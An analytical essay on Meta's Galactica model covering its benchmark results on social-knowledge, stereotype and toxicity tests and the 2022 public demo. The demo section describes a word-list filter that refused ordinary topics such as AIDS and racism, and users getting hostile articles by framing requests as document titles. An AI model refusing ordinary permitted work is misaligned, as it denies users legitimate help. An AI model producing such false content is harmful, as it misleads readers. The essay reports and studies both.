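Random guessing scores 25% on average on each of MMLU's 57 exams. The table compares the 120-billion-weight Galactica with OPT and with Chinchilla, a general model from DeepMind. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, March 2022) introduced Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens collected from the internet. The table includes high-school biology for comparison.

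| MMLU exam | Questions | OPT | Chinchilla | Galactica | Galactica's gap to Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-school biology | 310 | 27.7% | 80.3% | 69.4% | 10.9 ± 6.9 |
| High-school psychology | 545 | 25.5% | 86.6% | 74.3% | 12.3 ± 4.7 |
| Moral scenarios | 895 | 25.4% | 36.5% | 24.2% | 12.3 ± 4.3 |
| Sociology | 201 | 26.4% | 91.0% | 72.6% | 18.4 ± 7.5 |
| Professional psychology | 612 | 32.7% | 75.7% | 56.5% | 19.2 ± 5.3 |
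| Moral disputes | 346 | 28.2% | 77.5% | 56.6% | 20.9 ± 7.0 |
| Human sexuality | 131 | 26.0% | 86.3% | 58.8% | 27.5 ± 10.5 |
| High-school government and politics | 193 | 32.6% | 91.2% | 61.7% | 29.5 ± 8.1 |

The margins are two standard errors, calculated as if the two models' results were independent. Both models answered the same questions, so the true margins are probably a little smaller.

Galactica answered 405 of the 545 high-school psychology questions correctly, far more than it would get by guessing. Taylor and colleagues also searched the training text for runs of 13 words that matched the test questions. They found matches for one high-school psychology question, one sociology question and none of the professional psychology questions. Removing the matches hardly changed the scores. The search would miss paraphrased questions, but its results make simple copying an unlikely explanation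 for the scores.

In their main table of results, Taylor and colleagues gave Galactica no worked examples and most of the other models five. The same setting almost certainly applies to the psychology scores, although their table doesn't state it. Taylor and colleagues say elsewhere that Galactica's results are zero-shot unless marked otherwise, and the Chinchilla scores are identical to those Hoffmann and colleagues obtained with five examples. The five examples probably gave Chinchilla only a small advantage, because Galactica had already practised the format during training.

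Chinchilla is a better comparison than OPT, whose scores are a poor guide to what general text teaches. Most of OPT's scores are close to chance, and on the jurisprudence exam both OPT and BLOOM, another large open model of 2022, scored 0.0%. A program that guessed on all 108 jurisprudence questions would get every one wrong about once in 30 trillion attempts. Something must have gone wrong with the prompts or the scoring, perhaps because the models produced answers that the scoring program couldn't read. The same fault may have lowered their other scores. MMLU results can depend heavily on such details, and Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* examines why scores for the same models differ between sources.

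All these models are now old. In a September 2024 copy of Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models, the highest MMLU average was 89.4%, although nobody had vetted the entries. Chinchilla averaged 67.6%, and the usual estimate for human experts is 89.8%.

### Why the gap is smaller in psychology than in government

Chinchilla would probably beat Galactica on most exams even if their corpora contained equal amounts of text about people. It was trained with about 1.8 times as much computing, by the common rough measure of multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens, and on about 13 times as much distinct text. The biology results help to account for these advantages, because Galactica trailed by 10.9 points there even though its corpus was full of biology.

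In high-school psychology, the gap is 12.3 points, about what one would expect from Galactica's results in a science it had plenty of text about. Excluding psychology papers from one of its sources doesn't seem to have done much harm, probably because PubMed Central made up for them.

The gap in government and politics is 29.5 points, 17.2 points larger than the psychology gap. The margin of error on that difference is about 9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Philosophy (24.7 points) and high-school macroeconomics (24.1) also have large gaps. Galactica's developers excluded papers on all three subjects from the same source, and PubMed Central contains much less about them. American school courses on government also cover a lot of material that people see in the news, which the corpus mostly lacked.

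The gap in sociology falls between those in psychology and government. It is 6.1 points larger than the gap in high-school psychology, but the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points, so the two gaps could be the same size. These exams therefore don't show that Galactica had learned more about individual minds than about society.

Other results fit the explanation less well. The gaps in high-school European and world history are only 11.5 and 13.5 points, although the developers excluded history papers too. The history questions include extracts from documents, so they partly test reading. Human sexuality has one of the largest gaps, even though medicine was not excluded. That exam has only 131 questions, so the true gap could be as small as 17 points. It also covers relationships and attitudes, which medical papers may discuss less than general text does.

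The most puzzling result is in professional psychology, where Galactica trailed Chinchilla by 19.2 points, compared with 12.3 in high-school psychology. The margin of error on the difference between these gaps is about 7 points. Taylor and colleagues suggest that Galactica lagged in high-school subjects because its corpus consisted mostly of papers and so leaned towards graduate-level knowledge. If that also held for psychology, the gap should have been smaller on the professional exam. It may have been larger because professional exams ask about a psychologist's work as well as research findings. For instance, when a therapist may break a client's confidence depends on professional rules that research papers seldom spell out.

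Galactica's scores also depended on its size. The version with 30 billion weights scored 68.8% on high-school psychology, 65.7% on sociology and 50.5% on professional psychology. The largest version, trained on the same corpus, scored five to seven points higher on each. So the smaller model's wrong answers don't show that the information was missing from the corpus, and the same is presumably true of some of the larger model's wrong answers.

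All these scores reflect Wikipedia, the textbooks and the practice questions as well as the papers.

### Judging right and wrong

The "moral disputes" exam covers arguments in ethics, such as a particular philosopher's views on punishment or abortion. "Moral scenarios" is closer to social knowledge. Each question describes two actions in the first person, and the model must judge whether each is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. A question might pair "I returned the lost wallet with the cash still in it" with "I read my sister's diary while she was asleep". The four options are that both are wrong, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is.

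Galactica scored 56.6% on the arguments and 24.2% on the scenarios, slightly below chance. The format makes the scenarios hard, because a model has to judge two actions correctly and then match both judgements to the correct option. If it judged each action correctly 60% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would answer only 36% of the questions correctly. The low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Galactica had read about ethics without learning what people disapprove of.

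That is close to Chinchilla's score of 36.5%. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, got 40.2%. Both had trained on far more text about everyday life, and both did much better on moral disputes, where Chinchilla got 77.5% and Gopher 66.8%. Their results suggest that the scenarios were difficult for models of that period, whatever their training text. Asking Galactica about one action at a time would be a fairer test of its knowledge.

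### Hints, proverbs and films

BIG-bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks from hundreds of researchers. Taylor and colleagues used 57 of them, most of which have nothing to do with science. All the models they compared, including Galactica, received five worked examples per task. The table shows ten tasks that relate to people. The Chinchilla figures come from Hoffmann and colleagues, whose prompts may have differed.

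| BIG-bench task | Galactica 120B | OPT 175B | BLOOM 176B | Chinchilla 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intent recognition | 89.5% | 79.2% | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| Implicatures | 69.9% | 49.6% | 53.7% | 75.0% |
| Irony identification | 59.6% | 49.5% | 63.6% | 73.0% |
| WinoWhy | 56.4% | 39.7% | 38.0% | 62.5% |
| Causal judgment | 51.1% | 55.3% | 54.7% | 57.4% |
| Moral permissibility | 49.7% | 54.4% | 57.0% | 57.3% |
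| TimeDial | 40.8% | 22.2% | 24.4% | 68.8% |
| Movie recommendation | 36.8% | 52.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% |
| Understanding fables | 20.1% | 19.6% | 24.9% | 60.3% |
| English proverbs | 17.7% | 20.6% | 26.5% | 82.4% |

Galactica's highest score is on intent recognition, which tests whether a model can sort short commands of the kind people give to voice assistants. Despite its name, the task doesn't involve working out why somebody did something. In a similar dataset, Hugging Face's *snips built in intents*, a model would have to label "Transit directions to Barcelona Pizza" as a request for directions. Many of the answers can be guessed from key words such as "directions" or "play". BLOOM got the same score as Galactica.

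The implicatures task is much better evidence. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it. *Is the Pope Catholic?* (2023), which used the BIG-bench items to test later models, gives an example in which Mary says she has a lot of work, and her listener understands that she isn't coming to the party. The model has to decide whether such a reply means yes or no. In a similar item on Hugging Face, one person asks whether the other wants to give up so close to reaching their dream. The reply, "This was your dream. You'll manage," means yes. Working that out takes some idea of how people talk when they are leaving.

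Guessing would earn about 50%, roughly what OPT and BLOOM scored. Galactica's 69.9% is well above that, since two standard errors above 50% would reach only 57% even if the task had just 200 questions. Galactica was 5.1 points behind Chinchilla, a smaller gap than on any of the exams about people. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022), which built its own test, warns that the BIG-bench task contains ambiguous examples and overestimates how well models understand implicature. That weakens the claim that Galactica had mastered hints, but a model with no grasp of them should still have scored about 50%.

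TimeDial tests whether a model can fill in a missing time or duration in a conversation. If someone in a café says she'll be back after a quick phone call, a model should prefer "in five minutes" to "in five weeks". Galactica scored nearly twice as high as OPT but 28 points lower than Chinchilla. It apparently learned something about how long ordinary activities take, but much less than a model could learn from general text.

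WinoWhy gives the model a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The lawyer thanked the witness because she had told the truth", and a reason for thinking that "she" means the witness. The model judges whether the reason is a good one. Galactica scored 56.4%, its 30-billion-weight version 56.5%, Gopher 56.7% and OPT 39.7%. The first three models are very different, yet they scored within 0.3 points of each other on a two-option test. The most likely explanation is that each gave the same answer to nearly every question, and that this answer was right about 56% of the time. If so, Galactica's score does not show whether it understood the sentences, even though it was well above OPT's.

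The causal judgment and moral permissibility tasks test whether a model gives the answers that typical people would give. In a causal item, two neighbours might both water the same plant until it dies, and the model must judge whether the second neighbour caused its death. In a moral item, the model might have to judge whether it is acceptable to divert a runaway train towards one worker to save five. Both tasks have two options, so Galactica's scores of 51.1% and 49.7% are at chance. Chinchilla scored only about 57% on each, so these tasks barely distinguish a model trained on plenty of general text from one that wasn't.

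Galactica did a little better at identifying irony, scoring 59.6%. Its smaller version got 60.6%, so extra size didn't help. BLOOM did slightly better than both.

Galactica failed more completely on proverbs and fables. A proverb item tells a short story, perhaps about a man who saves his roof by fixing a small leak before winter, and asks which saying fits ("a stitch in time saves nine"). A fable item asks for the moral of a story. Galactica scored 17.7% on proverbs and 20.1% on fables, roughly what a model would get by guessing among four or five options. Chinchilla scored 82.4% and 60.3%, so a language model of the time could do these tasks.

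But OPT and BLOOM, which were trained on general text, also failed both tasks, so Galactica's failure can't safely be blamed on its scientific corpus. The larger Galactica also did worse than the smaller one, falling from 26.5% to 17.7% on proverbs and from 28.0% to 20.1% on fables. If the smaller model had learned some proverbs, the larger one should have learned at least as many, so both were probably guessing. The proverb scores in the Galactica paper all fit a test of only 34 questions, on which the drop would be from nine right answers to six.

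Movie recommendation gives the best reason to suspect a gap in Galactica's training text. The model gets a few films that somebody liked and picks another that the same person would probably enjoy. OPT and BLOOM scored about 50%, Chinchilla 75.6%, and Galactica 36.8%. Galactica had trained on Wikipedia's plot summaries, which lack information about which films the same viewers tend to like. Reviews and forum threads contain that information, but Galactica's corpus had almost none of them. The evidence is imperfect because some models may have had trouble with the format, as suggested by a 30-billion-weight version of OPT that scored 6.4%, far below chance. Still, this is the only one of the ten tasks where all three large general models beat Galactica by a wide margin.

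### Good text, practice questions or weak rivals

Galactica averaged 45.3% across all 57 tasks, weighted equally, compared with 42.6% for OPT and 42.2% for BLOOM. This surprised Taylor and colleagues, who had designed Galactica to trade some general ability for scientific skill. They suspect that better training text explains the result, because their corpus was carefully selected and mainly academic, while earlier open projects had focused too much on size and too little on filtering.

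Practice on the benchmark questions in its corpus may also have helped Galactica outscore OPT and BLOOM. The developers consider the BIG-bench comparison fair because the corpus contained no prompts in BIG-bench's default style. Galactica was therefore unfamiliar with the exact layout, but it had seen 36,334 prompts with yes-or-no answers. OPT and BLOOM may have understood more hints than their scores on implicatures show, but been worse at turning that understanding into a yes or a no.

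Practice can't explain the whole pattern, though. The causal judgment and moral permissibility tasks also require yes-or-no answers, but Galactica did worse than both rivals on them. The reading exams in its corpus gave it practice with short stories, yet it couldn't pick out the moral of a fable. Practice seems to have helped on only some tasks, perhaps because it does more to help a model use what it knows than to add new knowledge.

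The comparison with Chinchilla suggests that much of the headline result comes from comparing Galactica with weak models. Taylor and colleagues included Chinchilla in their MMLU tables but not in their BIG-bench table, although Hoffmann and colleagues had published its scores on all 57 tasks. Chinchilla averaged roughly 65% on those tasks, about 20 points above Galactica. Some of the other models' scores also seem to reflect faults rather than a lack of knowledge. BLOOM, for example, got 1.3% on a task about spotting anachronisms, while every other model in the paper got at least 47%.

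On the ten tasks above, Galactica averages 49.2% and Chinchilla 70.5%, a gap of 21 points. The gap is about the same across all 57 BIG-bench tasks, which include physics, logic puzzles and word games. By this rough measure, Galactica was not especially weak on tasks about people, relative to Chinchilla. However, results differ widely between tasks, and a different choice of ten would give a somewhat different gap.

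### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. People often get them wrong because of popular misconceptions, like the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Taylor and colleagues used a multiple-choice version with one true answer per question. A model that has learned what people commonly say may choose the popular answer over the true one.

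| Model | TruthfulQA score |
| --- | --- |
| Galactica, 125 million to 6.7 billion weights | 19% |
| Galactica, 30 billion | 24% |
| Galactica, 120 billion | 26% |
| OPT, 175 billion | 21% |
| BLOOM, 176 billion | 19% |

The largest Galactica scored 26%, five points higher than OPT, with a margin of error of about four points. That is still a low score, because guessing should get a little over 20% right, though the number of options varies by question. Increasing Galactica's size fiftyfold, from 125 million weights to 6.7 billion, did not change the score.

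One explanation for language models' poor scores on TruthfulQA is that they pick up misconceptions from the web. Taylor and colleagues removed most of the web from Galactica's training text, and the model still scored low. They concluded that the data alone doesn't cause language models' trouble with the test.

Their conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment is a weak test of it because Galactica's corpus contained misconceptions. Wikipedia describes many of them, and health researchers survey how many people believe them. Researchers also repeat myths in papers to refute them, as they do with vaccines and autism. The smaller Galactica models may also have failed for a simpler reason, such as not having learned the facts, and the overall percentage doesn't show whether a model was choosing popular errors or guessing.

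Chinchilla's result also suggests that web text isn't the main obstacle. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla scored 43.6% on TruthfulQA without worked examples, compared with 29.5% for Gopher, which was trained on the same collection of text. They infer that better modelling of the training text can be enough to improve TruthfulQA scores substantially. If misconceptions in web text kept scores down, a model that learned more from that text should have done worse, but Chinchilla did better. The Chinchilla and Galactica papers may have scored the test differently, so Chinchilla's 43.6% can't safely be compared directly with Galactica's 26%.

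### False beliefs and unfinished scenes

Taylor and colleagues do not report Galactica's results on several standard tests of everyday understanding, including HellaSwag, Social IQa and false-belief tasks. The model's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run these tests. The results should be easier to interpret than a score on CommonsenseQA, because the developers list CommonsenseQA's training questions as part of the corpus but list none of these three tests.

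HellaSwag would probably be the most informative benchmark. Each question gives the start of an ordinary scene, and the model has to pick the most plausible of four endings. *HellaSwag* (2019) opens with the example of a woman chasing a dog around outside, trying to give it a bath. A person knows that the dog is dry, isn't soapy yet and doesn't want to be washed. Scientific papers describe very few scenes like this. Chinchilla, a general model from the same year as Galactica, scored 80.8% without worked examples, far above the 25% expected from guessing. If Galactica scored 40%, that would be good evidence that its corpus had left out much of daily life.

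Social IQa is more relevant in principle because its questions are about people's motives and reactions. But Chinchilla scored only 51.3% on it, and guessing among the three options would score 33%. Models trained specifically on the test reached 83.2%, so models can learn to answer its questions. Because the gap between guessing and Chinchilla's score is so small, a poor result for Galactica would be hard to interpret.

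False-belief tasks test whether a model can keep track of what somebody wrongly believes. In one well-known version, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the correct answer is that she believes it contains chocolate. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) tested LaMDA, a conversational model that Google built in the same period as Galactica, on tasks from developmental psychology. LaMDA scored at chance overall on the tasks about other people's minds. If Galactica also scored at chance, it would be no worse than a model trained on conversation.

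If Galactica succeeded, the result would need checking too, because Galactica, like BioMedLM, might only be repeating papers that tell these stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews two ways to address this problem. Kosinski (2024) had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Ullman (2023) made small changes to the classic stories that removed the false belief. In one version the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original, often failed to account for the change.

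Later work found that models correct many of these mistakes when the story states the consequence outright, for instance that the character can see what is in the bag. If Galactica failed the transparent-bag story, the next step would be to add that sentence. A correct answer would then suggest that Galactica had trouble working out that people can see into a transparent bag, rather than trouble reasoning about beliefs.

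## Stereotypes and hostile text in Galactica: benchmarks and the public demo

Stereotypes are part of social knowledge, even when they are false or unfair. A person who has never heard that old people struggle with technology will not understand a joke that depends on it. A language model that regularly assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to the alternatives has probably learned the associations from its training text. Developers use stereotype benchmarks to check for prejudice, but the scores also give some idea of what a model has learned about people's beliefs.

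Taylor and colleagues ran two stereotype benchmarks and a test of abusive language on the largest Galactica. They concluded that it was "significantly less biased and toxic than existing language models". Within hours of the public launch, users were posting racist and false articles the model had generated.

### Pairs of sentences about different groups

*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) introduced a benchmark of 1,508 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ only in the words identifying a group of people. A pair might be "The old man couldn't work the ticket machine" and the same sentence about a young man. One sentence in each pair is about a group historically disadvantaged in the United States. American crowdworkers wrote the pairs, and five other workers checked each one.

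The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference. Taylor and colleagues compared Galactica with OPT and a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's general model. They report only percentages, but these are all consistent with the pair counts in this table.

| Subject | Pairs | GPT-3 | OPT | Galactica |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
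| Nationality | 159 | 61.6 | 62.9 | 51.6 |
| Gender | 262 | 62.6 | 65.7 | 51.9 |
| Physical appearance | 63 | 74.6 | 76.2 | 58.7 |
| Race | 516 | 64.7 | 68.6 | 59.9 |
| Socioeconomic status | 172 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 65.7 |
| Disability | 60 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Religion | 105 | 73.3 | 68.6 | 67.6 |
| Age | 87 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 69.0 |
| Sexual orientation | 84 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| All pairs | 1,508 | 67.2 | 69.5 | 60.5 |

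Galactica's overall score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the model clearly chose stereotyped sentences more often than not, though less often than the other two models. It chose them in 913 pairs, 135 fewer than OPT, and race and gender account for 81 of that difference.

There was no improvement on sexual orientation, where the three models chose the stereotyped sentence in 64, 66 and 65 of the 84 pairs. Galactica's scores for age and religion were also nearly the same as OPT's. Its scores for nationality, gender and physical appearance were all close enough to 50 that it may have had no overall preference on those subjects.

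The medical literature may help explain this spread. Many papers report that memory and physical strength decline with age, so a stereotypical sentence about a forgetful old woman also resembles a research finding. Much of the research on gay men concerns HIV. Researchers have less reason to repeat stereotypes about the French or the Germans. But Taylor and colleagues did not investigate the differences between subjects, and OPT's similar scores for age and sexual orientation show that general text can produce the same result.

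The scoring method could also affect the results. If the score is the probability of the whole sentence, it includes the probability of the group's name. A model trained on medical papers might assign "gay" a higher probability than "straight" because papers use it more often. It would then score many sentences about gay people higher than the same sentences about straight people.

### StereoSet's three scores

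The *StereoSet* (2020) benchmark, which other researchers later ran on the medical encoders, adds a third, meaningless option. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) reprints an example in which the context describes a man as an Arab from the Middle East. In the stereotyped continuation he is a terrorist, in the anti-stereotyped one he is a pacifist, and the meaningless one is about a dog that wants a walk.

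The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. Here too, 50 means no overall preference. A third score, called ICAT, combines the two:

$$\text{ICAT} = \frac{\text{LMS} \times \min(\text{SS},\ 100 - \text{SS})}{50}$$

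The formula uses the minimum because always choosing the anti-stereotype would be as one-sided as always choosing the stereotype, and either would give a combined score of 0. Galactica's LMS was 75.0 and its SS was 56.2, so the minimum of 56.2 and 43.8 is 43.8, and the combined score is 75.0 × 43.8 / 50 = 65.7. Taylor and colleagues report 65.6, presumably because they rounded later in the calculation.

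| StereoSet score | GPT-3 | OPT | Galactica |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language modelling (LMS) | 77.6 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Stereotype (SS), overall | 60.8 | 59.9 | 56.2 |
| Stereotype, gender | 66.5 | 63.6 | 59.1 |
| Stereotype, profession | 63.4 | 62.6 | 57.2 |
| Stereotype, religion | 59.0 | 59.0 | 55.1 |
| Stereotype, race | 57.4 | 56.8 | 54.8 |
| Combined (ICAT) | 60.8 | 60.0 | 65.6 |

Perfect scores would be 100, 50 and 100. Random guessing would score 50 on all three, so none of these models does much better than chance on the combined score. Galactica leads because its SS is closer to 50, while its LMS is no better than OPT's.

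### Balanced or ignorant

A score near 50 on either benchmark can mean that a model's training data contained a stereotype along with plenty of text contradicting it, that the data never contained the stereotype, or that the model can't interpret the sentence. The difference may not matter to a developer checking for prejudice, but it matters for judging what a model has learned about people.

Galactica's LMS on StereoSet was no lower than OPT's, which suggests that its low stereotype score wasn't due to trouble following everyday sentences. It could usually recognise a relevant continuation. But a model needn't have learned any stereotype about Arabs to recognise that "pacifist" describes a man and "my dog wants a walk" doesn't, so Galactica may still have learned some stereotypes and not others.

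On StereoSet, Galactica showed its strongest preference for stereotypes on gender, at 59.1. Taylor and colleagues used about 4,200 StereoSet items. According to *Evaluation of Social Biases in Recent Large Pre-Trained Models* (2023), nearly 85% of the benchmark concerns race or profession and 4% concerns religion, which leaves roughly 460 items on gender, with a margin of error of between four and five points. Galactica had therefore learned some gender stereotypes, so the 51.9 on CrowS-Pairs can't simply mean ignorance. The two scores probably differ because the benchmarks contain different stereotypes, or because Galactica's preferences on CrowS-Pairs ran in both directions and cancelled out.

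Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) questioned whether these benchmarks measure stereotyping at all. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, they examined four, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and found that the benchmarks often lack a clear account of what they measure and rest on ambiguities and unstated assumptions. The example about the Arab man shows how this can affect a score. Most people are neither terrorists nor pacifists, and "pacifist" is an uncommon word, so a model might rank it lower for reasons unrelated to Arabs.

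These objections weaken any single score more than the comparison, since all three models were tested on the same items. A flaw could still favour one model, as the different frequencies of "gay" and "straight" in medical papers might. Galactica's lower overall scores on two differently built benchmarks are reasonable evidence that it was less likely than OPT or GPT-3 to choose stereotypes, but poor evidence of how many stereotypes it had learned.

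### Continuing sentences from the web

The third test measures abusive language. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) introduced 100,000 prompts, each the first part of a sentence that the model has to continue. Taylor and colleagues chose 5,000 prompts at random and had each model write 25 continuations per prompt, or 125,000 in total. Each continuation was 20 tokens long, or roughly 15 words.

They scored the results with Perspective API, an automatic rater of online comments. *GLaM* (2021), a Google paper that used the same rater, describes the score as the probability that people would find a text rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make them leave a conversation. The Google researchers found that the tone of their model's continuations closely followed that of the prompt, which they call a common weakness of large models.

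Taylor and colleagues grouped the prompts by how abusive they were and averaged the toxicity ratings of the continuations, reporting the results only in a chart. Galactica's continuations were substantially less toxic than those of the other models, even after abusive prompts. This is consistent with its training data, which contained almost no forum arguments. When given half of an angry comment, Galactica may have reverted to the kind of prose it was trained on.

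The sampling method probably widened the gap. At each step, the models chose only from the most probable tokens, those that together made up 90% of the probability. If Galactica gave a swear word a low probability, this method would usually have excluded it.

### Whether science papers contain fewer stereotypes

Taylor and colleagues explain the CrowS-Pairs result by saying that OPT probably learned discriminatory associations from Reddit, and that stereotypes and discriminatory text are likely to be rarer in a scientific corpus. This is plausible, but they did not count stereotypes in either corpus. The models also differed in size, amount of training and vocabulary, so the type of text may not explain the whole difference.

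Training on specialist text doesn't reliably reduce stereotyping. The medical encoders in the 2021 StereoSet comparison generally scored as more biased than BERT and RoBERTa, perhaps because of hospital records in their training data.

Papers also repeat stereotypes without endorsing them, much as they repeat the suspected link between vaccines and autism. A psychologist who studies the belief that girls are bad at mathematics has to state it, often several times, and may print it as a questionnaire item.

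BioMedLM and GPT-Neo would be a better pair for testing the explanation. If papers contain fewer stereotypes, BioMedLM should score closer to 50 on CrowS-Pairs than GPT-Neo does. Comparing their LMS results on StereoSet would help to show whether BioMedLM scored near 50 only because it models the sentences poorly.

### The demo of November 2022

Meta opened a public website for Galactica on Tuesday 15 November 2022. Visitors could type a prompt and get a literature review, an encyclopedia article, lecture notes or an answer to a question, as Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) describes. The site carried prominent warnings, including one in capitals never to follow a language model's advice without checking it, according to CNET's *Meta trained AI on 48M science papers* (2022).

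Users soon obtained articles that were false, hostile or both. When asked about linguistic prejudice, the model generated the false claims that Black people have no language of their own and that immigrants speak no language other than that of their new country. Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense Before Being Pulled* reports this case and another in which the model generated a false account of Stanford researchers building software to find gay people on Facebook. Other users got an encyclopedia entry on the benefits of eating crushed glass. CNET reports that Galactica answered a question about vaccines and autism with no, then yes, then no again. Some articles also cited invented papers under real scientists' names.

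Nobody reported how many articles users requested or what share were hostile. People posted the most striking results, and some had set out to get them. The examples therefore show what the model could produce, but not how often it did.

The wording of the request also affects what an example reveals. Galactica had learned to continue documents, so a title that asserted something false or hateful prompted it to write the matching article. An article on the benefits of eating glass shows that the model could write in the style of an encyclopedia about anything. The article on linguistic prejudice is more revealing, because linguists study the subject and the request, as Gizmodo described it, was not hostile. The model may have taken beliefs that its training text described as prejudices and stated them as facts.

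### The topics the filter refused

The site also had a content filter, which blocked some ordinary scientific subjects. Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* reported that Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, got no results for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS". A message told users that their query had not passed the content filters and reminded them that this was a scientific model, according to an MIT Technology Review article in the AI Incident Database. The filter also blocked an article on naked mole rats but allowed a request for bomb-making instructions, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022).

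The explanation seems to be a list of forbidden words. In the 2024 interview *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Lambert remarked that companies now put block lists on their demos. Taylor, who led the Galactica project, replied that his team had done so too, and that this had caused its own backlash because such lists exclude words that are harmless in some contexts. The list presumably included "naked", which would explain the demo's handling of naked mole rats.

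The refusals therefore aren't evidence of what Galactica knew. The model had trained on much of the enormous medical literature on AIDS. The filter blocked direct requests about racism or AIDS, so users couldn't see how Galactica wrote about those subjects, but people who worded a hostile request differently could still get an article. The public examples probably make its knowledge of minorities look worse than it was, though it's impossible to tell by how much.

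### Withdrawal and later explanations

Meta took the demo down on 17 November. The team described this as a pause and kept the models available to researchers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained on Twitter that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". He told CNET that the team had withdrawn the demo because hostility on Twitter had distressed them. A Meta spokesman described Galactica as a research experiment and "not a source of truth".

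A year later, Meta's account was more self-critical. In VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model* (2023), Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, said that the company had probably misjudged what people would expect, had released the model without a guide to responsible use, and would now manage the release differently. Researchers had to apply for access to Meta's next model, Llama, when it was released in February 2023. LeCun said this was because of the reaction to Galactica.

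Galactica's lead developer gave the fullest explanation, in a statement that Willison (2023) reprinted on his blog. The developer said that the team had only eight people, was overstretched, and "lost situational awareness" by releasing a demo of a base model without checks. A base model has had no further training to follow instructions or refuse harmful ones. The team had hoped to learn what scientific questions people would ask. The developer blamed journalists for querying the model outside its field, but added that the team should have known better.

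In the 2024 interview, Taylor called the criticism "obviously overblown", and Lambert agreed. Taylor hinted that the public didn't know the true reasons for the withdrawal, and said he was unsure whether he could discuss them. He doubted that a better model would have changed the outcome, because many people still distrusted Meta over the 2016 American election.

### Mild continuations and hostile articles

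Galactica's low toxicity score is consistent with the hostile articles it produced in the public demo. The benchmark prompted the model with random snippets of web text and stopped each continuation after about 15 words. Demo users chose their own subjects and got whole documents, which leave far more room for a false claim about a group.

The format of the prompt probably mattered a lot. Lambert recalled that Galactica did badly when asked directly for a poem about a sad goldfish but well when the request was written as a document heading. Taylor agreed, and said that many malicious users of the demo had exploited this kind of prompt. The fragments in the toxicity benchmark have no such headings. An abusive half-sentence from a forum was unfamiliar text to Galactica, whereas the title of an encyclopedia article was the start of a kind of text it had been trained on millions of times.

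The automatic rater also measures rudeness, and prejudice can be polite. The false claim that a group has no language of its own contains no insult or swear word, and an encyclopedia's tone makes it sound more respectable. A rater built for online comments could easily give it a low score. A model that learned its style from papers would tend to express prejudice politely, as in this example.

Averages also hide rare results. If only 2% of articles on some subject were hostile, a user who asked 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one hostile article ($1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$). Thousands of people were free to try and to post what they found. The Google researchers behind GLaM thought even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would likely be a serious problem for a product.

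The stereotype benchmarks have a similar limitation, because they test how a model chooses between short, prewritten sentences. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that isolated pairs like those in CrowS-Pairs can't capture bias that emerges over a longer text. Giskard, a company that tests AI models, makes the same objection to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs and has models write open-ended stories instead. An equivalent test for Galactica would have it write full articles from neutral titles about different groups, and human readers would check the articles for false and demeaning claims.

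## Named people in Galactica: citations, biographies and invented papers

Galactica's training text contained real people's names mainly in the references of scientific papers, which link a researcher's surname to a piece of work, and in Wikipedia biographies, which describe people's lives. Taylor and colleagues tested in detail how well the model had learned the references, but they report no test designed to measure what it knew about the people.

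### How a reference became text

Many papers cite other work by number, and a language model can't learn who wrote what from a bare "[13]". Taylor and colleagues therefore replaced each reference with the cited paper's title and one author's surname, placed between two special markers. They give an example from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. In Galactica's version, the mention of "long short-term memory", a type of neural network, is followed by "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter" between the markers.

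During training, the model reads up to the opening marker, which signals that a citation comes next. It then predicts the title token by token, then the surname, then the closing marker. The probability it gives to the whole reference is a product of two parts:

$$P(\text{title, surname} \mid \text{context}) = P(\text{title} \mid \text{context}) \times P(\text{surname} \mid \text{context, title})$$

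The title is usually harder to predict than the name that follows it. A passage on neural networks could cite any of hundreds of papers, but after the title "Long Short-Term Memory", a model trained on many instances of this reference can predict "Hochreiter" with near certainty. The citation format therefore gave Galactica a lot of practice at predicting a paper from a subject and a name from a paper, but much less at listing a person's papers from their name.

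The format also left out most authors. The printed examples give only the first author's surname, so the reference to Sepp Hochreiter's paper omits his co-author, Jürgen Schmidhuber. In biomedicine the head of the laboratory is usually listed last, so the references would omit many senior researchers.

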